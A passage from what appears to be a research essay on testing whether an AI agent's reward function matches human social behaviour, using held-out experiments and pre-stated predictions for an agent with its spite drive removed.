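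The first row follows Campbell and Fiske's reasoning. If the fitted and held-out results involve the same construct but different methods, an agent can't pass just because it has learned how to divide money. The maze game also provides two effects to predict. Participants helped about 13 percentage points more often if the other player had helped them before, and about 10 points less often when they needed the keys themselves. The held-out row for punishment is a less demanding test because the victim and the onlooker use the same procedure, which may explain part of their high correlation.

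It also helps to hold out the results that the settings remaining after fitting predict differently. If those settings all predict the same response to the key, testing that response can refute the specification but cannot narrow down the settings. A very imprecise result, such as infants' choice of the helper in ManyBabies 4, will seldom do either.

If the agent fails the maze game and researchers correct this by adding a term to the reward function, the maze game becomes part of the fitted data, and the revised specification needs a different test. Anyone who expects several revisions should therefore keep some datasets in reserve.

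### Drives left out on purpose

These methods all assume that the agent should resemble people. Byrnes wants to leave out spite, so some mismatches will be intentional. With Setting A, the agent gives generously and punishes little, and a designer who had removed spite could say this was intentional. The designer could explain away almost any failure involving conflict in the same way, unless they had stated beforehand which human results the agent should not match, and by how much.

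It helps to start with a version of the agent that still has spite. If that version matches people on both punishment and giving, that is some evidence that the spite term does what human spite does. The designer then removes the term and predicts the effects before running the edited agent.

| Result | People | Prediction without spite |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer of a tenth | Usually reject it | Accepts it, apart from random errors |
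| Punishing generous contributors | Common in some cities | Stops |
| Punishing as an onlooker | Spend 32% of their money | Falls, but continues where it protects a victim |
| Giving in the dictator game | Give 32% | Does not change |
| Ultimatum offers to agents of the same kind | Offer about 40% | Falls, because nobody rejects low offers |

The first prediction follows directly from the reward function, but the third tests Byrnes's claim that an agent without spite can still oppose a bully. In people, punishing as an onlooker is closely correlated with punishing as a victim. If the same spite causes both, an agent without it might not punish as an onlooker either.

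Predictions also have to be numerical. Suppose the designer expects punishment by victims to fall to 8 per cent and gives that forecast a standard deviation of 3 points. The forecast replaces the human result in the implausibility formula. An agent that spends 10 per cent scores 2 / √(3² + 1²) = 0.63 and passes. One that spends 25 per cent is much closer to the human result but scores 5.4 and fails. Spite, or something that works like it, may have re-emerged through another mechanism, perhaps because Approval Reward led the agent to compete for status.

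Removing a drive also changes the society the agents learn in. People contribute far more to a public good when they can punish one another, so edited agents raised only with each other may learn weaker norms of sharing, even if their sympathy is unchanged. To separate this from the direct effect of the removal, the experimenter can raise some edited agents with programmed companions that punish at human rates, and others only with other edited agents.

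Any departure from the human data that is not on the list of intended differences counts as a failure. The prediction most likely to fail is that giving in the dictator game will not change. If the designer removes jealousy along with spite, and fairness depends on jealousy, as Byrnes thinks possible, giving could fall too. The designer would then have to reconsider which drives can be removed separately, and could not add the lower giving to the list.
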